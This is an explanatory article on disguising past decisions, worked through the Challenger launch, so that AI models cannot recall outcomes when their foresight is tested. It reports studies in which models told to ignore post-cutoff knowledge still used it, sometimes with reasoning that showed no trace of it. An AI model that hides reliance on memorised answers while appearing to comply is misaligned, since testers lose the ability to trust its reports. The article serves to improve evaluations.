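# Disguising past decisions so that AI models cannot recognise them when their foresight is tested

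## Why past cases are disguised before a model is tested on them

In a foresight test, an AI model forecasts the consequences of a decision from what people knew when they made it. The model is usually a large language model, which has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Suppose a government once devalued its currency. The tester gathers the reports, estimates and arguments that ministers had in front of them into a case file, which contains only what people knew at the time of the decision. The tester gives the model this file, asks what will happen to prices, wages and the government itself, and then compares the forecast with what happened.

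Past decisions are quicker to test on than current ones because their outcomes are already known. Testers can score a forecast the same day and run the same test on every new model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test as asking models about the future and scoring their forecasts as events unfold. But this can take months or years, and the effects of a devaluation or a peace treaty may take a decade to show, by which time the model will be long out of use.

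A model tested on a past case may already have read about the outcome. Each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, and almost everything in the history books happened before it. Outcome leakage is any route by which knowledge of what happened reaches the model's forecast. Memory is one route, and search is another. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 still brought up an article on how the American Electoral College works, a connection that hardly anyone would have made before the events of 6 January 2021. A tester can switch off the search engine, but removing what the model learned in training is much harder, so testers disguise cases to try to stop the model from recognising them.

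Another way to avoid the problem is to use only post-cutoff cases, meaning cases whose outcome became known after the model's knowledge cutoff, but there are few of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs and so the fewest usable questions, and that a fair comparison of several models needs questions that postdate all of their cutoffs. A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.) Only a model's release date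 is a firm limit, and using that date leaves even fewer cases.

Testers who want to use the rest of history therefore disguise it. A disguised case is a real case rewritten so that a reader should not be able to tell which event it describes. The lightest form is masking, which replaces names, dates or numbers with neutral placeholders such as "Company A". Heavier forms use realistic invented names, shift all the dates, change revealing details, or move the whole decision to an imaginary setting. All of this takes more work than the obvious alternative of telling the model to ignore whatever it knows about later events.

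### What a forecast can prove once the model has seen the outcome

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that no such instruction can make the test valid. They write about economic forecasting, but their argument is general and concerns identification. In statistics, a quantity is identified if the observable data would be enough, in principle, to determine its value.

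For a decision made at date *t*, the ideal forecast is the one the model would make if it had been trained by the same procedure, but only on text written up to *t*. This is the forecast the tester wants to know, and it is what "foresight" means here, since a forecaster at *t* could not have used later information.

Nobody has that model, however. The tester's model was trained on data that runs past *t* and covers the aftermath. Removing every later fact from the case file does not remove those facts from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 newspaper article on housing. A model whose training ended that year might class the article's tone as optimistic, while a model whose training included the crash of 2008 might class it as negative, even though the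 article contains nothing from after 2007.

Now suppose the model forecasts that the devaluation will bring down the government, and it did. If the ideal forecast was also that the government would fall, the model has shown skill. But the model would give the same output if the ideal forecast was that the government would survive and it simply recalled the outcome.

Suppose instead that the model forecasts survival, and is wrong. The error does not show that the model has poor foresight, or even that nothing has leaked. The model may have set the later facts aside and reasoned its way to a genuine mistake. It may equally have imitated a forecaster of the period, drawing on what it had read about what people expected at the time, in which case its answer need not depend on what the ideal forecast was.

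Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that any answer a model gives is compatible with every possible value of the ideal forecast, so a tester learns nothing about that forecast from the answer. Adding an instruction such as "use only data before 2010" changes the input but not the model's parameters, so the tester cannot tell whether the instruction worked, just as they could not tell skill from memory. The result also applies to further training meant to make a model forget. Without looking inside the model, a tester cannot tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has learned not to show it.

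This result shows what is possible when no further assumptions are made. A tester with good reason to think that memory played no part in an answer is in a better position than the theorem describes, and a disguise is meant to provide that reason. If nothing in the text leads the model to recognise the event, what it learned about the event in training should be less likely to shape the forecast. But the disguise doesn't remove that knowledge. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may be more likely to predict a crash after any housing boom, even one in an unnamed country.

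### Telling the model to forget

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found in 2025 that telling GPT-4o to ignore information from after a cutoff date did not make it less accurate about later years. They told it to use nothing from after 2010, then asked for the growth rate of the American economy in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 2.5% as the true rate, a threshold they chose because about half of the quarters lie above it. The model was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. Its average error was also smaller for the later quarters, at 0.05 of a percentage point compared with 0.11.

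For quarters after the model's real cutoff, accuracy was 40%. That figure comes from a separate test that asked for the growth rate without a pretended cutoff, and it is rough at best because it covers only six quarters. A much longer series shows the same pattern. When asked for the closing level of the S&P 500 share index on a given day, GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.6% for days before its real cutoff and about 17% for days after it. Telling it to use nothing later than the previous day hardly changed either number.

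The 98.0% also depends on where the instruction was placed. In that run it was in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation begins. When the researchers put it in the user's message, either instead of or as well as in the system prompt, GPT-4o declined to answer for most of the quarters after 2010, and was right on 67% or 69% of those it did answer. This lower score does not show that a tester could use the placement to stop a model from drawing on later figures. As with the poor forecast, the score is consistent with a model that could not reach those figures, but also with one that had them and answered as a restricted model would.

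Growth rates and share indices appear in print often, which may make them unusually easy to memorise. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested the instruction on more varied material, using 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus forecasting tournaments on subjects from business and technology to politics and entertainment. They told nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The models could only simulate ignorance on the about 200 questions settled before any of their cutoffs, but they really did not know the answers to the other 276, which were settled after all the cutoffs.

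The measure was the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in scores between the two sets of questions. If it had fully worked, a model would have done about equally well on both.

The later questions do not seem to have been much harder for people. Metaculus forecasters, judged on their predictions from the first two weeks of each question, scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data cover that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stop in September 2024, scored 0.204. General ability does not explain DeepSeek's better score, because GPT-5.1 was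 if anything slightly ahead on questions whose outcomes neither model could have known.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that models learn the outcomes of elections and wars more firmly because these events receive so much coverage. If this plausible conjecture is right, an instruction is least effective for the decisions a tester would most like to use. Their questions asked whether an event would happen by a given date, which is narrower than asking what a decision will lead to, so the 52% figure is not a reliable estimate for tests on military or medical decisions.

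Reading the model's reasoning does not help much either. Li and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering and checked it for references to anything after the pretended cutoff. More than 98% of the answers contained no such references, but the gap remained. It was larger in models specially trained to reason at length (0.097, against 0.067 for the others), although their reasoning contained such references slightly less often.

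Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratification votes that it should not have had access to. Other answers are harder to judge. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, a Gemini Pro model noted that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10 to 20% as a rough starting point, and settled on 4%. There was no ceasefire. A careful forecaster at the end of 2022 could well have given the same probability, so the answer doesn't show whether the model used news from 2023.

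### The same problem in people

Psychologists found this problem in human judges half a century ago. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students read passages of about 150 words on real events and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. The passages covered the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two clinical cases from psychotherapy. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting one of the four outcomes as the true one, a different outcome for each group, so three of these groups received a false report. In all 24 comparisons, students who read that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than the first group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

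Fischhoff then tried the equivalent of the instruction to forget. New students received an outcome and had to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". The effect shrank only to 9.2 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failed ones. The successful attempt, from 2021, repeated this second experiment with 890 people.

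In these experiments, Fischhoff could measure the effect of knowing the outcome because the first group of students did not know it. That group serves the same purpose as the ideal forecast in the argument of Lopez-Lira and colleagues. There is usually no such comparison for a language model already trained on the history, because nobody has trained the same model on text that stops at the right date.

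Fischhoff looked for events familiar enough for the students to give an intelligent answer, but obscure enough that they would not know what had really happened. He did not disguise the events, and the passage on Nepal keeps its names and date. A student in Jerusalem or Beersheba in the 1970s probably would not know how a border war of 1814 turned out, but a language model may well have been trained on the history book from which Fischhoff took the passage.

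Forecasting researchers went further and changed the names. Knowledge at Wharton reported that one of them, J. Scott Armstrong, had role-players re-enact recent events from real organisations, whose identities he disguised so that nobody would recognise them. Kesten Green built on this work in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). He took six real conflicts, four of them from Armstrong's earlier studies, and compared three ways of predicting what the parties had decided: asking game theorists, asking people who used no special method, and having groups act the conflict out. The role-players were right in 64% of cases, the game theorists in 37%, and the people using no special method in 28%. Green and Armstrong later put eight conflicts to experts and to students. One was a disguised version of a border dispute between Iraq and Syria in the 1970s, according to *Don't Trust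 Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a press release from INFORMS, the society that published the study. The experts were right 32% of the time and the students 29%, while guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

Green's brief account of how he prepared his cases covers most of what a tester of AI models has to worry about. He based one case, "Zenith Investment", on a television documentary about an investment decision at British Steel. He disguised the company but, he writes, did not alter the situation "in any substantive way". He then showed the description to a professor, who judged it accurate. The professor had taught with the documentary for years and had once worked at British Steel for one of the managers in it. A second case, a nurses' pay dispute, existed in two versions that differed only in the names of people and organisations. The names were changed because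 a participant had objected to playing a real person, not because of concerns about memory. The "Panalba" case, about a drug company, came from Armstrong, who had made up some details to make it obvious how extreme the case was.

Green also asked the game theorists whether they recognised any of the situations. One recognised a dispute between artists and a government over funding, and Green dropped that answer. Among the role-players, one woman recognised the British Steel case but did not remember what the board had decided. People, at least, can recognise an event without knowing how it ended, and a test can still be valid when they do. Green could rely on his participants to tell him what they recognised, but a model's answer to the same question cannot simply be trusted.

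### Two demands on a disguise

A disguise must meet two requirements. The first is that the model does not recognise the case. Changing the names is often not enough. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o could still identify many of the companies behind masked business documents. Even if a model fails to name the event when asked one question, another question may reveal that it recognises the case.

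The second demand is fidelity, the degree to which the disguised case still poses the same decision, with the same evidence and the same likely consequences. Without it, the recorded outcome is no longer the right answer. Armstrong's additions to the Panalba case may have been harmless, but a forecaster who reads them is responding partly to an invented situation, while the tester scores the forecast against the real outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add a related condition for masking, that the model must still do better than chance on the masked text. Otherwise, a bad score could mean either that the model lacks skill or that the masking has removed information anyone would need to make a forecast.

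In the devaluation example, a model trained on a wide range of text might recognise the event from the size of the country's reserves, the currency it had pegged its own to and the date of the next election. A minister would have wanted to know the same facts before deciding.

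## Choosing cases and writing down only what was known at the time

Famous decisions are the easiest to document, but a model is also more likely to remember them. On 28 January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, had advised against it the evening before. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that June, questioned the people involved and printed the charts they had argued over, the fax with Thiokol's final advice and an hour-by-hour chronology. Few decisions made in a single evening are so fully recorded, but that record and decades of writing about the decision are probably in the training data of every large model.

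A model is less likely to know the outcome of an obscure decision, such as a small town's choice of where to build a reservoir, than of a famous one. But the only surviving record may be the minutes of one meeting, and in that case nobody can say what else the councillors knew.

It is unclear how much choosing obscure cases helps. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) assume that models have strong recall for well-known stocks and are close to guessing for obscure ones, which their measurements only partly support. They used this assumption to build a correction for memory in tests of AI stock traders. They asked five models which way a company's shares had moved after a given date, without showing them any financial data, and applied a stronger correction where a model was unusually sure of its answer for that date. On average, the correction was stronger for five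 giants, including Apple and Nvidia, than for six smaller companies, including Crocs and Boston Beer, in three of the models, but weaker in the other two. The difference was largest in a DeepSeek model, which averaged 1.06 for the giants and 0.11 for the smaller companies. A Llama model showed the reverse pattern, with 0.35 for the giants and 0.65 for the smaller companies.

The smaller companies are not obscure, though, and a model can be sure of an answer without remembering it. All five models were small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a larger one may remember cases that these did not. A sensible compromise is to use thoroughly documented decisions that few people have written about, such as those in court files or the reports of minor inquiries. By that standard, the Challenger launch decision is a poor choice for a real test. It is still a good worked example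 of disguise, because anyone can check a disguised version against the record, and a business-school exercise called Carter Racing already moves the decision to a motor-racing team.

### Cases picked for how they ended

The Challenger launch is so well documented because it ended in disaster. Governments rarely hold inquiries into launches that went well, so a tester who picks the best-documented decisions will collect mostly failures. A model can then score well by predicting failure every time. If 18 of 20 cases ended badly, a model that gives a 90% chance of disaster in every case, without reading the files, gets an average Brier score of 0.09, far better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The same forecast would have been useless at NASA, where all 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster had come back safely.

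People mostly write about overruled engineers when the engineers turn out to be right. A file in which managers overrule an engineer therefore suggests an ending, even to a model that hasn't been told how often the engineers were right.

Paleka and colleagues compare testing on past events to a visit from a time traveller. If a traveller from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, if a test held in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that a forecaster could use such reasoning on at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. Their remedy is to use a question only if, whichever answer proved true, it could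 have been confirmed by the time of the test. A forecast about the ten years after a treaty therefore requires a treaty at least ten years old, even if it collapsed in the first month.

Questions can also leak the answer when testers write them backwards from news reports. One set asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set and gave it no news to read. On the multiple-choice questions, it picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time. The same method reached only 55% and 59% on questions from Metaculus and Manifold, forecasting sites where people ask about events in advance. A question about Challenger can be just as revealing if it asks whether a seal in the right-hand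 booster will fail. Testers can avoid this by asking what condition the shuttle and its crew will be in at the end of the flight.

The main remedy for choosing cases by their outcome is to pair each case that ended badly with one that looked similar at the time and ended well. An obvious partner for Challenger is the shuttle launch of 24 January 1985, the coldest until then, in which hot gas damaged the booster seals but the crew returned safely. The match is imperfect because Thiokol did not raise temperature as a cause of seal damage until two weeks after that flight. A model could therefore tell the two cases apart just by looking for an objection to the launch.

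The morning of the Challenger launch provides a closer match. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carries the crew), told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA launched anyway, and the Presidential Commission later found that the ice had not caused the accident. A question about ice damage is therefore much like one about the seals, because in both cases worried engineers lacked the data to prove their point, but it has the opposite answer.

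Pairing cases also fixes the base rate, the share of cases that end badly, at one half, so a model that always predicts disaster does no better than chance. But overruled objections presumably end in catastrophe far less than half the time, so a model with realistic expectations would look too optimistic on such a set. To correct for this, the tester can tell the model what share of the cases ended badly and compare its score with the score from giving that share as the answer every time. Asking each question once without the case file is also useful, because if the model still beats the base rate, it is drawing on something other than the evidence.

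### How hindsight gets into the file

The person who writes the case file usually knows the ending, and Fischhoff's students could not set such knowledge aside even when he told them to. The easiest mistake is to quote at length from the warning that proved right and leave out the rest. In July 1985, before the Challenger accident, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote to his vice president that a failed seal could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order". His memo belongs in the file, but so does a briefing from the following month, in which Thiokol and NASA's booster managers concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. Thiokol's request in December that NASA close the seal problem in its tracking system belongs there too, along with the fact that engineers were still working on the problem.

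Hindsight also shows in the wording. The Presidential Commission titled one chapter "An Accident Rooted in History" and called the meetings of 27 January "fateful". Such language is natural in an accident report, but in a case file it would reveal the outcome. Less obvious words do this too. "Ignored" and "led to" both imply a result, and "warning" implies that Boisjoly was right, whereas the people on the call spoke of a "concern".

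Later analysis is harder to spot, because it may contain no new facts. On the evening of 27 January, the managers looked at the temperatures of the flights that had suffered seal damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F (12°C to 24°C) with no clear pattern. After the accident, the Presidential Commission added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. This comparison makes the danger look obvious, but nobody had made it that evening. If the file includes it, the tester is giving the model the most important step in the reasoning. A tester who wants to see whether the model will take that step can supply the raw flight records, provided that the decision-makers could have consulted them. The tester should note that these records include more than the decision-makers discussed.

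Even the choice of what to count can reflect the outcome. The figure of three in 20 matches the Presidential Commission's table of flights only if we count just the "field joints" between the booster's segments, the type that failed on Challenger. If we also count the nozzle joints, the table shows erosion or escaping gas on eight of the 20 warmer flights, which weakens the contrast with the cold ones. Counting only field joints was partly justified by what was known at the time, since Thiokol had named them as the greatest potential risk in August 1985, but a file should give both sets of figures.

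### Fixing the moment, the documents and the questions

The tester should first decide whose decision it is and when they made it, because the file's contents depend on both. For Challenger, a natural choice is about 11 p.m. Eastern time on 27 January, when four managers at Thiokol had to say whether they still advised against the launch. Ten hours later the decision lay with NASA's Mission Management Team under Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. A file for that meeting would mostly be about ice, including Rockwell's doubts and NASA's calculations that falling ice would miss the orbiter. It would leave out the engineers' objections to launching in the cold, because nobody had told Aldrich about them.

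After that, the tester collects only documents that existed at the chosen moment. A date on a web page is not enough to establish this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tests the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 past forecasting questions each, finds pervasive leakage of later information, and recommends frozen copies of the web with reliable time stamps. *Hindcast* (2026) similarly uses a fixed archive of public posts from Reddit, a discussion site. Its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and the model can search only posts that were in the archive at a chosen moment before the outcome.

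Figures also need to be the ones available at the time. Paleka and colleagues mention that in 2002 the energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer hold the original numbers. Anyone who judged the company in 2000 had seen only the originals. A genuine old document can also mislead if the tester found it because of what happened later, like the Electoral College article that came up in the search for "jan 6". A better way to choose documents is to start from what the decision-makers had in front of them, such as the agenda, the charts and the reports they cited.

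Some of the Challenger evidence survives only as testimony from people who already knew the crew had died. Two NASA managers, Judson Lovingood and Stanley Reinartz, were on the same 5:45 p.m. call with Thiokol, but Lovingood remembered a recommendation to delay the launch, while Reinartz remembered only questions that needed looking into. The tester can use testimony where no written record exists, but should include only what people said and did, label the testimony as a later recollection, and give both versions where witnesses disagree.

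The file should also list the options available at the time. Thiokol's managers could keep to their engineers' advice not to launch below 53°F, suggest waiting for a warmer hour, or approve the launch as planned. Nobody could have redesigned the joint that night, although that looks like the right answer now.

Finally, the tester writes down which outcomes to score, and for whom, before any model sees the file. The documents show what people thought was at stake, which for Challenger included the crew's survival, the condition of the seals, the launch schedule and Thiokol's relationship with NASA. The accident also ended NASA's plan to send a teacher into space, an effect that does not appear in the record of that evening's discussion. A tester may score such effects too, but choosing them after the models have answered makes it tempting to add the ones a favoured model happened to mention.

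### What Thiokol and NASA knew on 27 January 1986

Each booster was a steel tube made in several segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings kept in the hot gas from the burning fuel. When the booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would move too slowly. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

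According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's managers had the following evidence by 11 p.m.:

- The forecast was for a low of 22°F (−6°C) overnight and about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m.
- On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F. Hot gas had got past the first ring in two field joints and left jet-black soot in the grease behind it.
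- A launch in October 1985, at 75°F, had also left soot behind the first ring, but less of it.
- In laboratory tests, a ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F (38°C), lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F (10°C).
- In two other tests, at 30°F (−1°C), a ring had sealed under pressure, though in a test device and not in a real joint.
- Rings with pieces 0.125 inches (3.2 mm) deep cut out of them had still sealed in tests. The deepest erosion on a field joint in flight was 0.053 inches (1.3 mm).
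- Since December 1982 NASA had classed the joint as a part without a dependable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.
- All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely.

The two sides disagreed about whether cold had caused the damage. On the evening's second call, someone pointed out that the warm October flight had also left soot. Boisjoly replied that the January soot had been far worse, but when asked to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do so. The two sides also disagreed about the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that it would seal the joint if the first ring was slow to seal, while the engineers feared that the joint might open too far for it to work.

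A dispute about who had to prove what lay behind this. Thiokol first recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by this but would not launch against the company's advice. Mulloy objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch and, by his own account, said it might mean waiting until April. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, later testified that the company had ended up trying to prove that the motor would not work and had been unable to do so.

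At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

The case file stops there, and what happened next belongs in the answer key. The four managers reversed the recommendation. At about 11 p.m. one of them, Joe Kilminster, told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and advised going ahead. NASA launched Challenger at 11:38 the next morning, with the joints at an estimated 31°F (−1°C). A seal in the right-hand booster failed, the crew died, and NASA grounded the remaining shuttles. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason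 and Lund remembered calmly discussing the engineering facts and having to make a judgement call.

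## Replacing names and shifting dates

Without a disguise, the Challenger case file would reveal the event in its first line, which mentions NASA, Thiokol and an evening in January 1986. The simplest disguise changes only the names and dates. Most research on how to do this comes from people who remove names from medical, legal and business records to protect privacy. They want to stop a stranger from identifying a patient, while a tester wants to stop a model from recalling what happened next, so their results only partly apply here.

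### Building the replacement table

The tester first makes a table that lists every name in the file with a replacement for each. The table has to cover people, organisations, places and products, in every form the documents use. Morton Thiokol, for example, also appears as "Thiokol", and as "MTI" on the fax with its final advice. Colleagues called Lawrence Mulloy "Larry" and Arnold Thompson "Arnie". The table should also include titles and code numbers that identify one person or thing, such as "51-L", the number of Challenger's last flight.

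Software misses some names. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a project that removed names from training text, it missed an estimated 10 to 13% of mentions and was more likely to miss rare names. Those are the worst ones for a tester to miss, because a rare name like "Boisjoly" points to one event, while "Thompson" could belong to many. Running several programs together catches more names but also flags more harmless text. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran 13 programs on 1,268 court judgments. The programs still left a name in 47 judgments, and they flagged about 15% of the text that identified nobody, which in a case file could include the evidence.

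A tester with 20 or 30 cases can check every file against the table by reading it, which is slower but safer. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) points out that a single missed name defeats the purpose. Its leak test searches for Russian surnames in all their grammatical cases, because searching only for the dictionary form would miss the others. English needs less of this, but possessives and abbreviations still have to match.

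Software should replace the entries in the table in order from longest to shortest. Suppose "Morton Thiokol" is to become "Harlow Denning", and "Thiokol" on its own is to become "Denning". If the software replaces "Thiokol" first, every "Morton Thiokol" becomes "Morton Denning", which still contains half the real name. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) applies a similar rule to numbers. It searches for nine-digit bank codes before five-digit postcodes, because the postcode search would otherwise match part of a bank code.

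The result still needs checking for errors. If "Thiokol" becomes "Denning Company", then "the Thiokol company" becomes "the Denning Company company". A worse error happens when a new name is also one of the names to be replaced. Suppose Thiokol's Robert Lund becomes "Robert Hardy", and a later row of the table replaces the surname of George Hardy of NASA. Software that applies the rows in order will rename Lund twice and give a Thiokol vice president the same surname as a NASA engineer. It is safer to make all the replacements in one pass over the original text, match whole words only, and avoid any new name that already occurs in the file.

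Each person also needs to keep the same new name throughout. Maier and colleagues found this hard to automate. Their program ignored titles, so it matched "Dr. Weber" with "weber", but it did not match "Weber" with "Kay Weber". In a large collection of company e-mails, the rate at which a person's new name changed between documents reached 37.7%. The program also made the opposite error, giving different organisations the same new name, at a rate of 17.3%. In the Challenger file, giving Boisjoly two new names would make him look like two engineers objecting to the launch. If the table of new names listed first names separately, Thiokol's Arnold Thompson would be confused with NASA's Arnold Aldrich.

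Using the same invented name throughout can weaken privacy. If a patient is "Paul" everywhere except for one "Roger", a reader can tell which name is real. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, therefore kept the previous invented name only half the time and otherwise picked a new one. In simulations where the software missed one name in a thousand, this cut the share of medical documents with an exposed name from 27.1% to 0.1%. But they counted a real name as exposed only if it appeared more often than the most repeated invented one. That protects against a reader who has never heard of the patient, but a model that has read about Boisjoly may react to his name however many others surround it. The Thiokol call would also be impossible to follow if the speakers' names kept changing.

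### Placeholders, roles and invented names

The new names themselves can take several forms. For Challenger, the table might offer these choices:

| In the record | Placeholder | Generic role | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Company A | the booster manufacturer | Harlow Denning |
| NASA | Agency A | the space agency | the Federal Flight Bureau |
| Roger Boisjoly | Person 1 | a seal engineer | Paul Garnier |
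| Robert Lund | Person 2 | the vice president for engineering | Frank Whitlow |
| Challenger | Vehicle A | the spacecraft | Resolute |

Initials are a poor replacement for names, although German courts often use them. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes an experiment in which 54 law students tried to identify the parties in 50 published judgments. Initials were almost four times as likely as complete omissions to be part of a confirmed identification.

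Placeholders are the easiest replacements to apply and to check, since any name left in the text is a mistake. Each should have a number or letter, so that a reader can tell one company from another. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, compared several kinds on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. On a set of multi-step reasoning problems, it scored 0.73 with the real names, 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with bare labels such as "[CITY]", and 0.52 when a blank or a fixed marker replaced every name. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, because the researchers first put the real names back into the answers, which is unreliable when every city has the same label.

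Even with numbered placeholders, the model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on questions that required it to combine information from several retrieved documents. The reasoning problems also contained dozens of names each, so the number of names does not explain the difference between the two tasks, and it is hard to predict how placeholders would affect a forecast. Some of the damage came from masking names that were never secret. In a question about solar eclipses, the software masked "Earth" and "Sun" as place names, and the model chose the answer in which the Earth's shadow falls on the Sun. Deußer and colleagues also told the model that the text was anonymised, which made no consistent difference.

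Realistic replacements, or surrogates, keep the text readable. Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization*, trained a program to work out which words in clinical notes refer to the same person or thing. It scored 0.706 when trained on the original notes, 0.506 on masked notes and 0.617 on notes with surrogates. The models a tester would use are much larger and may cope better with masks. Surrogates also have to make sense, but one automatic method they tried replaced "23 October 1996" with "Michaelmas".

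A stronger reason to prefer surrogates is that placeholders seem to make it easier for a model to recall the real name. Maier and colleagues marked one person in a document and asked a language model to pick the right name from ten candidates, so guessing would score 10%. On court judgments that are freely available online, the model scored 99.5% with the original text, 34% with placeholders and 11% with surrogates. On a widely copied collection of news and other texts, it scored 63% with placeholders and 29% with surrogates. On hospital letters with restricted access, both scores were close to chance. The gap appeared only where the model had probably seen the documents in training, which suggests that it was remembering the names.

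According to the researchers, a placeholder leaves a gap for the model to fill with the name it remembers, while a surrogate puts a competing name there. The protection is therefore weaker than the 11% score makes it look, because both versions contain the same clues and swapping the surrogates for placeholders turns one into the other. When the researchers told the model how the replacement worked, its score on the judgments rose from 11% to 16.5%. A model that reads about "Harlow Denning" may fail to name Thiokol and still lean towards predicting disaster, because the rest of the story is familiar.

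Surrogates can also bring in associations. An invented company carries few, but calling NASA "the European Space Agency" would give the model another agency's budget and safety record to reason from. Swapping one real name for another does not always do harm. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) reports a test in which nine models predicted what kind of event would come next between particular countries. Consistently shuffling the countries' names changed accuracy by between +1.4 and −2.3 percentage points. But most of the models were small, and they worked from bare lists of up to 100 recent events. A full case file that replaced Iraq with Peru would give a model far more chances to apply what it knows about Peru.

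Generic roles avoid false associations and show who had authority over whom. *GSM-Agent* (2025) instructs an automatic rewriter to replace names with references such as "the manager" and to keep all facts, numbers and relationships. Roles become clumsy when several people hold similar posts, as the four Thiokol managers did. They can also be as revealing as a name. For example, "an agency that launches people into space" fits very few organisations.

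In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) extended the idea to products. They asked models to forecast the effects of 33 real changes in organisations, such as software teams adopting AI coding assistants. For ten, they replaced the names of organisations and units. The other 23 had failed a first check for recognition, so they gave only the type of organisation and described how a product worked instead of naming it.

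For a file like Challenger's, it probably works best to give the main people and organisations invented names, each introduced once with a role, and to identify anyone who appears only briefly by role alone. Any replacement can remove evidence, though. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) finds that in company transcripts, much of the information that predicts a credit downgrade is in the names of firms and executives, the figures and the dates. Similarly, NASA's managers knew Thiokol's record, which a model can't take into account if the company is renamed Harlow Denning.

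### Three ways to treat dates

The usual method is a date shift, which adds the same number of days to every date in the file and so preserves the interval between any two events. Changing each date separately could reverse the order of events. *Privacy of Study Participants in Open-access Health and Demographic Surveillance System Data* gives the example of a child born on 15 May who dies on 1 August. Moving each date at random by up to 60 days could put the death on 2 June and the birth on 14 July. In the Challenger file, separate changes could place Thiokol's August briefing before Boisjoly's July memo.

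Shifting every date by the same number of days preserves the intervals between events but can put the weather in the wrong season. Adding 180 days to Tuesday 28 January 1986 gives Sunday 27 July. The file would then contain a forecast of hard frost on a summer night in Florida, and a careful reader would conclude that the file was faulty or that the launch site was in the southern hemisphere. The tester cannot leave out the temperature, because the argument was about the cold.

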